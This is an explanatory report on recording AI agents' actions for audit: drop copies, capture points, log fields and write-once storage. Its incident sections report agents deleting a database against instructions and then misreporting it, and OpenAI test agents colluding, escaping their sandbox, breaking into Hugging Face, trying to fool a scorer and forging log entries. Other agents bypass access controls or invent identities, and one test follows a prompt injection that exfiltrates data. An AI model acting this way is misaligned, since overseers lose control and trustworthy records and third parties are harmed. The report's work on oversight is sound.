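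Evaluators normally run the harness themselves, so the paper has little on protecting logs from the agent or its operator, but its advice on what to search for applies well to live systems. It gives deleting a database as an example of a rare event. People can easily check a handful of suspected cases by hand, so the search should miss as few real cases as possible and accept false alarms. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that a log without the agent's instructions is often useless for judging misconduct. In the shop, the delete command looks reasonable until someone reads that the developer asked for 40 rows.

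### What to copy

An operator who can get both actions and reasoning should copy both. The actions, instructions and tool replies are the evidence of what happened, while the reasoning is closer to testimony. It can help an investigator find the right hour of a long run, and it may be the only evidence of intent, but it shouldn't be enough to excuse an action that looks wrong. Storing the two separately would let a monitor judge the actions before it reads the model's explanation of them.

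If cost or the provider's terms allow the operator to record only the actions or only the reasoning, it should record the actions, because nobody can check the reasoning against events without them. The operator would lose some ability to detect quiet sabotage and deliberate underperformance, but the reasoning might not have revealed them anyway.

The record should also show when reasoning is missing and why. Astra sometimes writes no reasoning, and some providers withhold the reasoning their models write. Unless the copy distinguishes an empty chain of thought from a withheld one, an auditor who finds a blank won't know whether the provider has any reasoning to request.

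## What have incidents shown about the records agents leave?

A real incident closely resembles the online shop's false report. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with an agent made by the company Replit. He had told the agent to stop making changes. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him the deletion was permanent. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature regardless, and it restored the data.

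Lemkin had the chat, in which the agent admitted the deletion and wrote that it had "panicked". Replit had the saved versions of the database, which proved the agent's account of the damage wrong. Neither record shows why the agent ran the command, since "panicked" is only the explanation the model gave afterward.

A drop copy would have shown Lemkin the exact command and when it ran, without his having to ask the agent. It wouldn't have corrected the agent's more dangerous mistake, which was about whether Replit could restore the database. That depended on Replit's backups, which a list of the agent's actions doesn't describe, so Lemkin could only find out by trying to restore it.

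### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the live production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they contacted each other and got online.

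Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but used its models for free in their analysis.

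The dates below come from the companies' own reports, and the times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert at OpenAI leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity brings down an internal server. Responders find that agents had gained administrator-level control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
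| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that leads to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
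| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Secondary accounts differ on some of these details. For example, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment to 9 July, the day Hugging Face's records begin, but OpenAI's report places agents on the internet a day earlier.

### What Hugging Face could recover

Hugging Face's own security monitoring detected the intrusion. In its first disclosure, the company credited an AI-assisted system that had linked several warning signals. But according to noze, the later timeline showed that several security tools had produced warnings, and the company hadn't combined them or raised their priority as it should have while the attack was running.

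The first disclosure mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. The timeline gives about 17,600 actions, and an animated replay published with it, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily figures that noze lists add up to the same number, with 7,677 actions on 11 July. The whole period lasted just under four and a half days, across five dates.

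These are the actions Hugging Face recovered, and the agents probably took more. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of where the number comes from. The agents had taken over an outside machine used by a cloud provider's customer and made it their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with its own platform's logs. The reconstruction lacks the logs it didn't retrieve, and the company's summary doesn't estimate how much they contained.

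The detailed account depended on logs from the outside machine, which the agents fully controlled and could have deleted at any time. Hugging Face would then have had only what its own systems had recorded.

The recovered logs were also hard to read because the agents had encrypted much of what they sent. Hugging Face deciphered most of it. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that were found after decryption. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety rules blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

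Hugging Face had better evidence of the damage. It concluded that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. But on 16 July it still didn't know which AI model was behind the attack. The shop's database log also recorded the damage but didn't identify the model responsible.

### How the two companies matched their records

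On 17 July, after learning of the break-in, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI already had transcripts in which its own agents planned and carried out the attack, but nobody there had connected them to the break-in.

The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While following it up, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face also reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The programmer Simon Willison describes the exchange over the credentials in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), a chronology he assembled from a talk OpenAI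 gave at a security conference.

This was unplanned reconciliation. The stolen credentials were the shared identifier that let the companies match their records, as an execution identifier does in trading. The match came nine days after the agents broke into Hugging Face and four days after the disclosure.

OpenAI could probably have made the connection sooner with the records it had, and better storage would not have shortened the delay. When it later gathered transcripts for the independent investigators, its searches included one for mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The same search on 16 July would very likely have led OpenAI to its own agents.

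### What OpenAI's records added

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from two records that OpenAI held. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised on an internal server. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and full chain of thought from one agent's run.

These records showed how many agents had taken part, which Hugging Face's July reports had not established. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Activity on the board peaked on 11 July, which was also the busiest day in Hugging Face's reconstruction, so records from two companies put the height of the attack on the same day.

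The transcripts also changed the likely explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. This is plausible, since OpenAI's figures show that ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. Either motive would lead an agent to search for the same private files, so an investigator with only a log of actions would struggle to tell the two motives apart.

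That reading of the motive has its own weakness. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One of them missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. They saw no sign that the assistants had lied, but they aren't confident they would have caught a lie.

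Neither record was complete. The transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments reset during the run. An unknown share of the transcripts broke off early.

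To measure the gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Like any reconciliation, this test can't detect activity missing from both records, and the agents also communicated in places that the copy of the board didn't cover.

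The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, then provided a much larger set after the investigators pointed out the limits of the smaller one. Wijk and colleagues could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on the company's searches and on its word that nobody had redacted the transcripts.

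The investigators also had doubts about the message board's integrity. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the systems that held it. The investigators found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

The investigators also found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators read. In a September 2026 preprint, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found that most of the agents they tested could alter their own locally stored traces. According to press reports, they do not claim that agents currently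 do this deliberately.

### What a drop copy would have changed

A live copy of the agents' actions would have filled the most basic gaps. Every entry would have had a time, and a reset couldn't have erased actions already sent to storage. If the system had also copied the board's messages as agents posted them, administrator rights gained on 19 July couldn't have been used to change the record of a message from 8 July. If OpenAI had shared the copy, Hugging Face could have relied less on a machine that the attackers controlled.

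The false entries are a harder problem, because a system that observes an action at the wrong point would copy a false entry into write-once storage.

A drop copy alone probably would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI already had warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders found agents using an improvised board during an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of the server, but the tests resumed two days later with new restrictions. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the messages at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning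 signs and failed to act on them. A more complete record would have given the responders better evidence, but they already had enough to stop the run.

A live copy might have helped if an automatic reviewer had checked it as it arrived. OpenAI offers such a reviewer in its products but hadn't used it in these tests. OpenAI later tried it on some of the runs and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This result is preliminary and comes from the company whose agents did the damage.

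Keeping a drop copy also doesn't determine who may read it. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' traces. Before OpenAI's technical report came out, eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported that OpenAI hadn't publicly agreed to release them. Wijk and colleagues read more than a thousand transcripts, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty passages of the original reasoning.

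Other outsiders had to work from what the agents had left in public. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence team describes finding 544 objects in two public repositories and retrieving 510 of them. The uploads covered less than nine hours of the attack. In Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, independent researchers describe reconstructing more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code from a collection of public links. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found, but it hadn't known about the collection, which had been online for more than two months. The researchers could check the companies' accounts only because the agents happened to use public services.

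### Twelve weeks in Australia

Much less is public about an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on a government portal and opened non-public files on 18 June 2026. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, didn't receive notice until 10 September.

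OpenAI presumably had a trace of the agent's run, and the agency presumably had the portal's access logs, but the article describes neither. It also doesn't explain the twelve-week delay. OpenAI may have discovered the access late, or known about it and taken time to report it. A drop copy could have shortened the delay only in the first case, and only if someone had searched it for signs of unauthorised access.

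The copy would have been more useful once the notice arrived. An agency that kept its access logs for 60 days, for instance, would have had none left from 18 June. A copy kept longer in write-once storage would still have held every request the agent made, so investigators could have worked out which files it opened. But the copy would have belonged to OpenAI, so the agency would have had to ask for it.

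### An hour at the AI Security Institute

AISI dealt with an incident much faster during its own tests in July 2026. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's human maintainer to approve it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team contained the incident within an hour, though the article doesn't make clear whether that hour began with the agent's first action or with the alert.

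The monitoring observed the network from outside the agent. The invented identities might have fooled the maintainer, but they couldn't hide the data leaving the system. This is good evidence for observing agents out of band, though it comes from a single incident and a secondary account.

However, network traffic shows little about what an agent is trying to do. Traffic through an anonymity network is normally encrypted, so AISI would have needed the agent's trace or the project's public pages to learn about the malicious code and the invented identities. A drop copy taken before encryption would have contained the agent's messages to the maintainer, readable and in order. It probably wouldn't have sped up the response, because the team acted on the network alert alone. OpenAI's monitoring also produced an alert from outside the agents on 27 June, but the staff who investigated it let the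 run continue.

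## Where should the copy of an agent's actions be taken?

An exchange's drop copy needs only a few kinds of message, because a firm can place, change or cancel an order and the exchange can accept, reject or fill it. An agent with a command line can run any program on its machine, write and run a new one, or call any service for which it has a password. Nobody can list all these actions in advance, and no single system handles them all as the exchange does for orders.

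*The Blueprint Already Exists*, an essay by ssavitt that proposes financial record-keeping as a model for agents, describes the match between trading and AI agents as "exact". The need for a record is similar, since in both fields an automated system acts for people who may later have to prove what it did. The match is much looser on how to get that record. The essay also recommends records that let an investigator replay a decision by running the agent again on the same inputs. A conventional trading program should give the same output each time, but a language model may not, so a different result on replay would prove little.

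*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* finds a similar contrast inside the computer. On many operating systems, almost every attempt to read stored data goes through one narrow function, so a monitor placed there misses very little. Agents have no such interface, because each tool or add-on can open files or fetch web pages in its own way. The number of tools is also growing fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, which covers only public collections for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

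An operator therefore has to choose among six main capture points, the places in the system where a recorder can copy an agent's actions.

| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses | Readability | Who could alter or disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the model | Text sent to the model and its replies, including tool calls | Whether the harness ran a tool call | High | Administrators of the connection |
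| Harness | Instructions, tool calls and replies, in order | What a command did once it started | High | Anyone who can change the harness or its files, often including the agent |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Every call that passes through it, with inputs and reply | Actions by any other route | High | The gateway's administrators |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made on one machine | The purpose of an action and its effects elsewhere | Low, because one action produces many small events | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
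| Network exit | Destination, time and size of traffic | Changes on the machine itself and usually the content of traffic | Low | The network's administrators |
| Service acted upon | The request and what it changed | The original instruction and actions elsewhere | Varies by service | The service's administrators and any account with rights over its log |

### The deletion from six positions

In the online shop, a recorder on the connection to the model would capture the instruction to remove 40 test rows, the delete command, the reply "success" and the false summary. It would show that the model output the delete command, but not that anything ran it. The harness log would also show that the harness ran the command at 14:02:07. A gateway in front of the database tool would record the same command and reply where the agent can't edit them.

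The operating system would record a program connecting to the database, and might record the text of the command if the tool had passed it to a separate program. The network exit would show a short exchange with the database server. That exchange would look much the same if the agent had only counted customers.

Only the database's log is sure to contain the figure 1,204. Many databases return a count with each reply, so the number may well have crossed the network, but encryption would normally hide it there. The tool then discarded the count before replying to the harness. A gateway could have recorded it only if it sat between the tool and the database, rather than between the harness and the tool. Product descriptions that promise a "gateway" often don't say where it sits, though in this case its position determines whether anyone learns about the other 1,164 customers.

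### Recorders inside the agent's program

The harness is the easiest place to put a recorder, because it already handles the instructions, tool calls and replies. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes a recorder built into the agent's own program, which can add an entry before a function runs, after it finishes and when it fails. The recorder is meant to log the parameters of every tool call and the reasoning behind it, but the sample code for the entry made before an action keeps only the function's name, the session, the time and the stage. In the shop, such an entry would show that the agent had run a database command, but not which one.

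A recorder of this kind has the same permissions as the rest of the program, so anyone who can change the program can change the recorder. TRACE, the research system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), at least hides its recorder from the agent. An extension to the harness saves the full text assembled before each call to the model, the request as sent, the tool calls and any changes to files in the workspace. Researchers can then check what the model was given at each step. This works well for experiments, but the agent may still be able to access a hidden recorder.

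Everyday agents usually have weaker protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined four popular open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. It rated OpenClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot as having no protected system logging, and NemoClaw as having some. In its tests, outside attackers could tamper with the log files of every agent except Nanobot, even NemoClaw. The researchers recommend letting only the agent's runtime write to the log, in storage that is append-only or tamper-evident. Besides tool calls, they would log events such as new add-ons and changes to the agent's memory, which can alter its behaviour long afterwards.

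A harness's log can be false even if its entries are fingerprinted. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a test from the preprint *Hearsay*, in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test is small, but the reason for the result is general, because if an entry is false when the harness writes it, its fingerprint will match the false entry.

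### The Redpanda design

With a gateway, the recorder runs outside the agent's program. In May 2026, Akidau and colleagues presented the Redpanda Agentic Data Plane, which uses one gateway for requests to models and another for tool calls through MCP. They require an out-of-band channel to work across different systems and from one agent to the next. The channel also carries limits on what agents may do. For example, if an agent may make only ten trades an hour, a counter in the gateway enforces the limit regardless of how the model interprets its instructions.

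Their demonstration manages investment portfolios for several clients. One agent looks for market news and posts its findings to a separate message channel for each client. Another reads the findings, checks the client's holdings, available funds and price history, and recommends a trade with an estimated value and a written reason. If the value is below a set threshold, the platform passes the recommendation to a third agent, which places the order with a broker. If it's above the threshold, the platform holds the order until a person approves or denies it, and a denial also leaves a record.

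The agents message each other only through channels that the platform controls, and their requests to models and tools go through the two gateways. To each message and request, the platform attaches a trace header, a short label that identifies the chain of events it belongs to. An auditor can use these labels to follow a trade from the first news search to the broker's confirmation. The agents don't write the labels, so they can't drop a step from the trace.

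The tool gateway also supplies the client's identity, which it works out from the agent's credentials. The agent doesn't name the client when it requests a portfolio's current holdings, so the model can't open the wrong portfolio by filling in the wrong name. The record of whose portfolio it opened doesn't rely on the model either.

The agents, the client database and the brokerage service all ran outside Redpanda's platform, so the demonstration is decent evidence that the design can work with other companies' systems. It's weaker evidence that the gateways would record every action. An agent can't easily avoid the model gateway, because it never holds a key for the model provider. But an agent with a broker's password and open internet access could place an order that neither gateway recorded. The demonstration's agents also have a fixed set of tools, which makes their actions much easier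 to record than those of an agent with a command line.

The platform decides whether a trade needs human approval by comparing the agent's own estimate of its value with a threshold. Akidau and colleagues argue that a compromised agent can't avoid approval by understating the value, because the platform makes the decision after the agent has finished, but their paper describes no separate calculation of the value. An agent that valued a $50,000 trade at $500 would apparently avoid approval, and the audit trail would record the $500 figure. The mistake would show up only when someone compared the audit trail with the broker's confirmation.

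Akidau and colleagues leave the cost and delay of their gateways to future work. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record. Most people would not notice a delay that short, because a model often takes seconds to write its next tool call.

### Watching the machine and the network

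A gateway may record that an agent ran a script but not what the script did. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, argue that a single command can bypass recorders built into the agent's software, so they put theirs in the operating system. They use eBPF, a technology that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Other programs rely on the kernel to open files, start new programs and connect to the network.

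The AgentSight recorder collects two streams. The first is the text passing between the agent and the model, which the recorder reads on the agent's machine before encryption or after decryption. The second comes from the kernel and lists the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes.

AgentSight links the streams by tracking which program started which, so it can trace a command back to the agent even through several layers of scripts. It also looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both streams. Matching by time is the least reliable of these methods, since several agents on one machine might easily act within the same half-second. A second model then checks the combined record for signs of trouble.

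In one test, the researchers asked a coding agent to build a program from a project whose documentation directed it to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 raw events into 37, covering everything from the web page to the upload, and the second model identified an attack. A person could read 37 events in a few minutes. But when the researchers monitored six agents developing software together, 3,153 events remained after merging.

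AgentSight slowed the three tasks in the speed test by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. These figures are rough because the researchers ran each task only three times with the recorder and three times without it, and an agent's running time varies from run to run.

Kernel monitoring can miss some of an agent's actions, so Zheng and colleagues' claim that it leaves no system action unobserved is too strong. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, which used kernel monitoring with eBPF to check its own experiments, warns that a monitor attached to one process can miss other processes that process creates. It can also miss containers, which are isolated environments for running software, because a separate background program starts them. The researchers extended their monitor to handle both cases, and it then covered every combination they tested.

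Another weakness of an operating-system recorder is that an agent could probably switch it off after gaining administrator rights on the same machine, as OpenAI's agents did on an internal server. A monitor outside the machine should therefore raise an alarm if the recorder's events stop arriving.

A recorder at the network exit avoids this problem because it runs on different equipment. AISI's monitoring caught an agent this way. But the destination of traffic can be uninformative. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* points out that a messaging platform's servers carry conversations with both harmless and malicious contacts. A log might show only that the agent had contacted the platform.

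### The nearest thing to an exchange

The service the agent acts on is most like the exchange because it carries out the action, as the shop's database carried out the deletion. The other capture points record a request, or signs that one is on its way.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour. It is an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet and hasn't adopted the draft. The user's system would record what the user asked for and approved, the agent would record its decisions and any tasks it handed to others, and the service would record the outcome. No single observer would then need everyone's full trust.

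The records would normally go to a store separate from the agent, because an agent's record of its own actions isn't enough to settle a dispute with an outsider. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow agents to keep their own stores and exchange records over their existing connections. They acknowledge that this requires more trust in whoever runs the agent. It also wouldn't count as out-of-band.

A service is still a poor substitute for an exchange in several ways. It may keep a log without sending anyone a live copy, and different services may use different formats. A service's log may also name a person instead of the agent, as the shop's did. The shop owns its database, so its log lacks an exchange's independence. When an agent changes a file on its own machine, no outside service is involved, so the operating system is the closest equivalent to an exchange.

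### What each entry should contain

A log can include every action and still omit details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records an agent's database call but not the query or the data returned. They distinguish coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, from fidelity, the share of necessary details kept for each action. They also show that a single missing field can make a question impossible to answer, however many events the log contains.

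For the shop's deletion, a usable entry would have these seven fields. The agent's name and the sequence number are invented.

| Field | Entry for the deletion | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Agent 17, with its model and software version | The deletion looks like the developer's own work |
| Who delegated the task | The developer, with the instruction to remove 40 test rows | Nobody can compare the command with the request |
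| Exact parameters | The full delete command, including its condition | The entry shows a deletion but not its target |
| Result | "Success" from the tool and, from the database, 1,204 rows deleted | The damage stays unknown |
| Time | 14:02:07, by the recorder's clock | The entry is hard to place alongside other logs |
| Sequence number | 212 | A lost entry leaves no visible gap |
| Linking identifier | One code shared by all records of the task | Investigators have to guess which entries belong together |

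According to a draft submitted to the IETF for a standard agent audit trail, current logs don't link actions to an agent's identity and lack the session structure needed to reconstruct a sequence of decisions. *AI-Auth* (2026), another draft standard, would require each agent to have a unique identifier that stays the same for as long as that identity exists. The log entry should also name the model, but a provider may change the model behind a name, so TRACE records both the model it requested and the model the provider reports using.

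The delegation field is harder to fill in when agents give tasks to other agents. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses an add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, the investigator can't see that A started the task. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent, the booking agency's agent and the airline's agent all handled the request, and the user can't tell which was at fault without records that link all three agents.

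The source of each field also matters. In a teaching example Zhao invented, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation for one email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The confirmation shows only that the chat window registered a click under that user's account. An auditor who relied on the agent's log would have counted the email as approved.

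According to Zhao, a September 2026 draft from an IETF working group lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, which include the action requested but not its exact parameters, such as the recipient of an email. Some parameters are too large or too private to copy in full. The mail gateway in Zhao's example keeps a fingerprint of each attachment, which is enough to check whether two records refer to the same file, but nobody can read the file from its fingerprint.

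An action's full result may not be known for some time. An email can bounce the next day, and a customer may take weeks to notice a missing account. ssavitt suggests adding a pointer to the outcome once someone can observe it. In write-once storage, the pointer would have to go in a new entry that refers to the old one.

The recorder should assign the sequence numbers, as an exchange does for its drop copies, because an agent that numbered its own actions could leave one out and number the rest consecutively. Refused and failed attempts need numbers too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, has it blocked by a policy check, then rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log has only the approved version, an auditor can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the policy.

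The linking identifier should cover a whole task, and some proposals go further. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) ties each tool call to a session, a plan and the permission it used. With these links, an investigator could find every call that used a particular permission after the agent changed its plan.

### Why one record isn't enough

Auditors can't detect a missing log entry by checking that the other entries are complete. In a later part of Zhao's example, the agent's log lists three external emails with attachments, and its signatures and fingerprints all pass inspection. But the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which until the gateway also records which program sent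 each email.

Zhao proves that no inspection of the agent's log alone could show that every email had approval. Suppose the agent sends three approved emails and logs them all. In a second scenario, it also sends a fourth, unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, including the signatures, so any method that reads only the log must give the same result for both. If it confirms the firm's claim, it will be wrong in the second scenario.

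An auditor can disprove the firm's claim with one confirmed email that has no approval, provided the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the auditor has to match every email in the gateway's log to an approval.

The proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. Real logs can contain invented entries, as OpenAI's transcripts did, so the comparison has to run both ways. Looking up each of the gateway's entries in the agent's log finds emails that the agent's log omitted, and looking up each of the agent's entries in the gateway's log finds entries for emails that nobody sent.

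Records taken at the harness and at its connection to the model are a poor pair to reconcile, because the harness writes most of the text it sends to the model. If a faulty harness reported "success" for a command it never ran, both records would contain the same error.

Zhao recommends naming a second recorder for every type of action with serious consequences and routinely comparing the records. In the shop, the database could be the second recorder for deletions, alongside a gateway in front of the tools. For a coding agent with a command line, the operator could compare the connections that the operating system reports with those that leave through the network exit. Outgoing traffic with no matching connection would show, without any decryption, that the operating-system recorder had missed something or stopped working.

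## How does write-once storage work, and what does it leave open?

Once a recorder has made an accurate copy, write-once storage has to keep it intact until somebody needs it. The methods for doing this have changed a lot since the 1990s, mostly because of one rule about brokers' records.

### From burned disks to software locks

The protection was originally physical. In 1993 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting brokers keep records on optical disks. A laser permanently burned a pattern into a metallic film on the disk.

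The SEC made this change in Rule 17a-4. The rule's current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, also requires brokers to keep the daily record of purchases and sales for at least six years, and business communications such as emails for at least three.

The SEC's final rule (1997) required brokers to keep electronic records only in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" format. It named no particular technology, but in practice this meant optical disks. Brokers also had to make a duplicate, use a system that automatically checked that each recording had worked, and account for everything they entered.

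Brokers and storage companies later asked whether ordinary magnetic disks could qualify, although a computer can overwrite them repeatedly. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) allowed them, provided that hardware and software codes built into the system blocked every change. One such system stores an expiry date with each record, prevents the record from being altered or deleted before then, and frees the space afterwards.

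Passwords weren't enough for the SEC, because they limit who can change a record but don't prevent changes. A digital fingerprint of a record wasn't enough either, because it doesn't preserve the original. The month after the SEC issued this interpretation, a press release on the website of Dell Technologies (2003) cited it while promoting EMC Centera, a disk-based product. In 2019 the SEC also accepted locks that consist only of software.

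Brokers who stored records on burned disks could rely on the film to prevent changes, but those who use a software lock rely on the code, whoever can update it, and whoever can physically reach the underlying disks. Anyone could still lose or break a burned disk, which is partly why the SEC wanted duplicates.

### The audit-trail alternative

Many brokers told the SEC that write-once storage was expensive and hard to search, and that they used it only to satisfy the rule. Their everyday systems updated with every trade, while the write-once system held snapshots that hardly anyone opened. In the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the agency's chair compared the old standard to burning a music CD and said it was time to move on.

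The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) kept write-once storage as an option and added an alternative. A broker may now use a system that allows changes, as long as it keeps a trail that records every modification and deletion, the time of each, and the person responsible if there was one. The trail must also hold enough information to re-create the original. Brokers could use the alternative from early 2023, and the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) gives 3 May of that year as the compliance date.

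Trade associations had asked for a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because an examiner can't directly test whether a system meets that standard, but can test whether it reproduces a record that someone has changed or deleted.

The audit-trail alternative fits AI agents poorly in two ways. The SEC added "if applicable" to the requirement to identify the person who made a change, after a commenter pointed out that automated processes often make the changes. That is sensible for a broker's ledger, but someone investigating agents usually wants to identify the automated process. The trail also covers only final records, so a broker needs one for its daily list of trades but not for each update during the day. An auditor of agents mostly wants to see the intermediate steps.

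Write-once storage is the better choice for auditing agents. The audit-trail option lets a firm keep its records in the same system it uses for business, which may well be where its agents work. SEC staff usually ask for records from a broker's everyday system, but if they suspect alteration they ask for the write-once copy, which a broker that uses only an audit trail doesn't have.

### One log entry in Amazon S3

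Amazon S3 is a cloud storage service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It keeps files, which it calls objects, in containers called buckets. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains S3's write-once feature, Object Lock.

Object Lock works only in buckets that keep versions. When someone saves an object under a name that already exists, S3 keeps the old version and adds the new one. Each version has its own identifier and lock.

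Suppose the shop's recorder saves its entry for the deletion as an object named "212", in a bucket with a default retention period of one year. S3 stores an expiry date for the lock with the object version, one year after it created that version. The lock is in compliance mode, the stricter of S3's two modes. An employee with wide permissions then tries to hide the deletion of the 1,204 rows.

| Attempt | How S3 responds | What happens to the original |
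|---|---|---|
| Save a new entry "212" with the figure 40 | It accepts the entry as a new version | It remains as an older version |
| Delete "212" by name | It reports success and adds a delete marker | It disappears from the ordinary view but remains stored |
| Delete the original version by its identifier | It refuses | It is unchanged |
| Shorten the retention period | It refuses | It is unchanged |
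| Lengthen the retention period | It accepts | It stays locked for longer |

The first two attempts appear to work. An investigator who opens only the current version of "212" will read 40 or find nothing, and has to request the older versions to see 1,204. A recorder that numbers its entries never needs to reuse a name, so the shop should investigate any second version or delete marker.

In the other mode, governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a locked version or change its lock. They must also state in the request that they want to bypass the lock, but the S3 web console includes this statement by default, so an authorised user who deletes a locked record there needs no extra step. AWS suggests governance mode for testing retention settings before committing to them.

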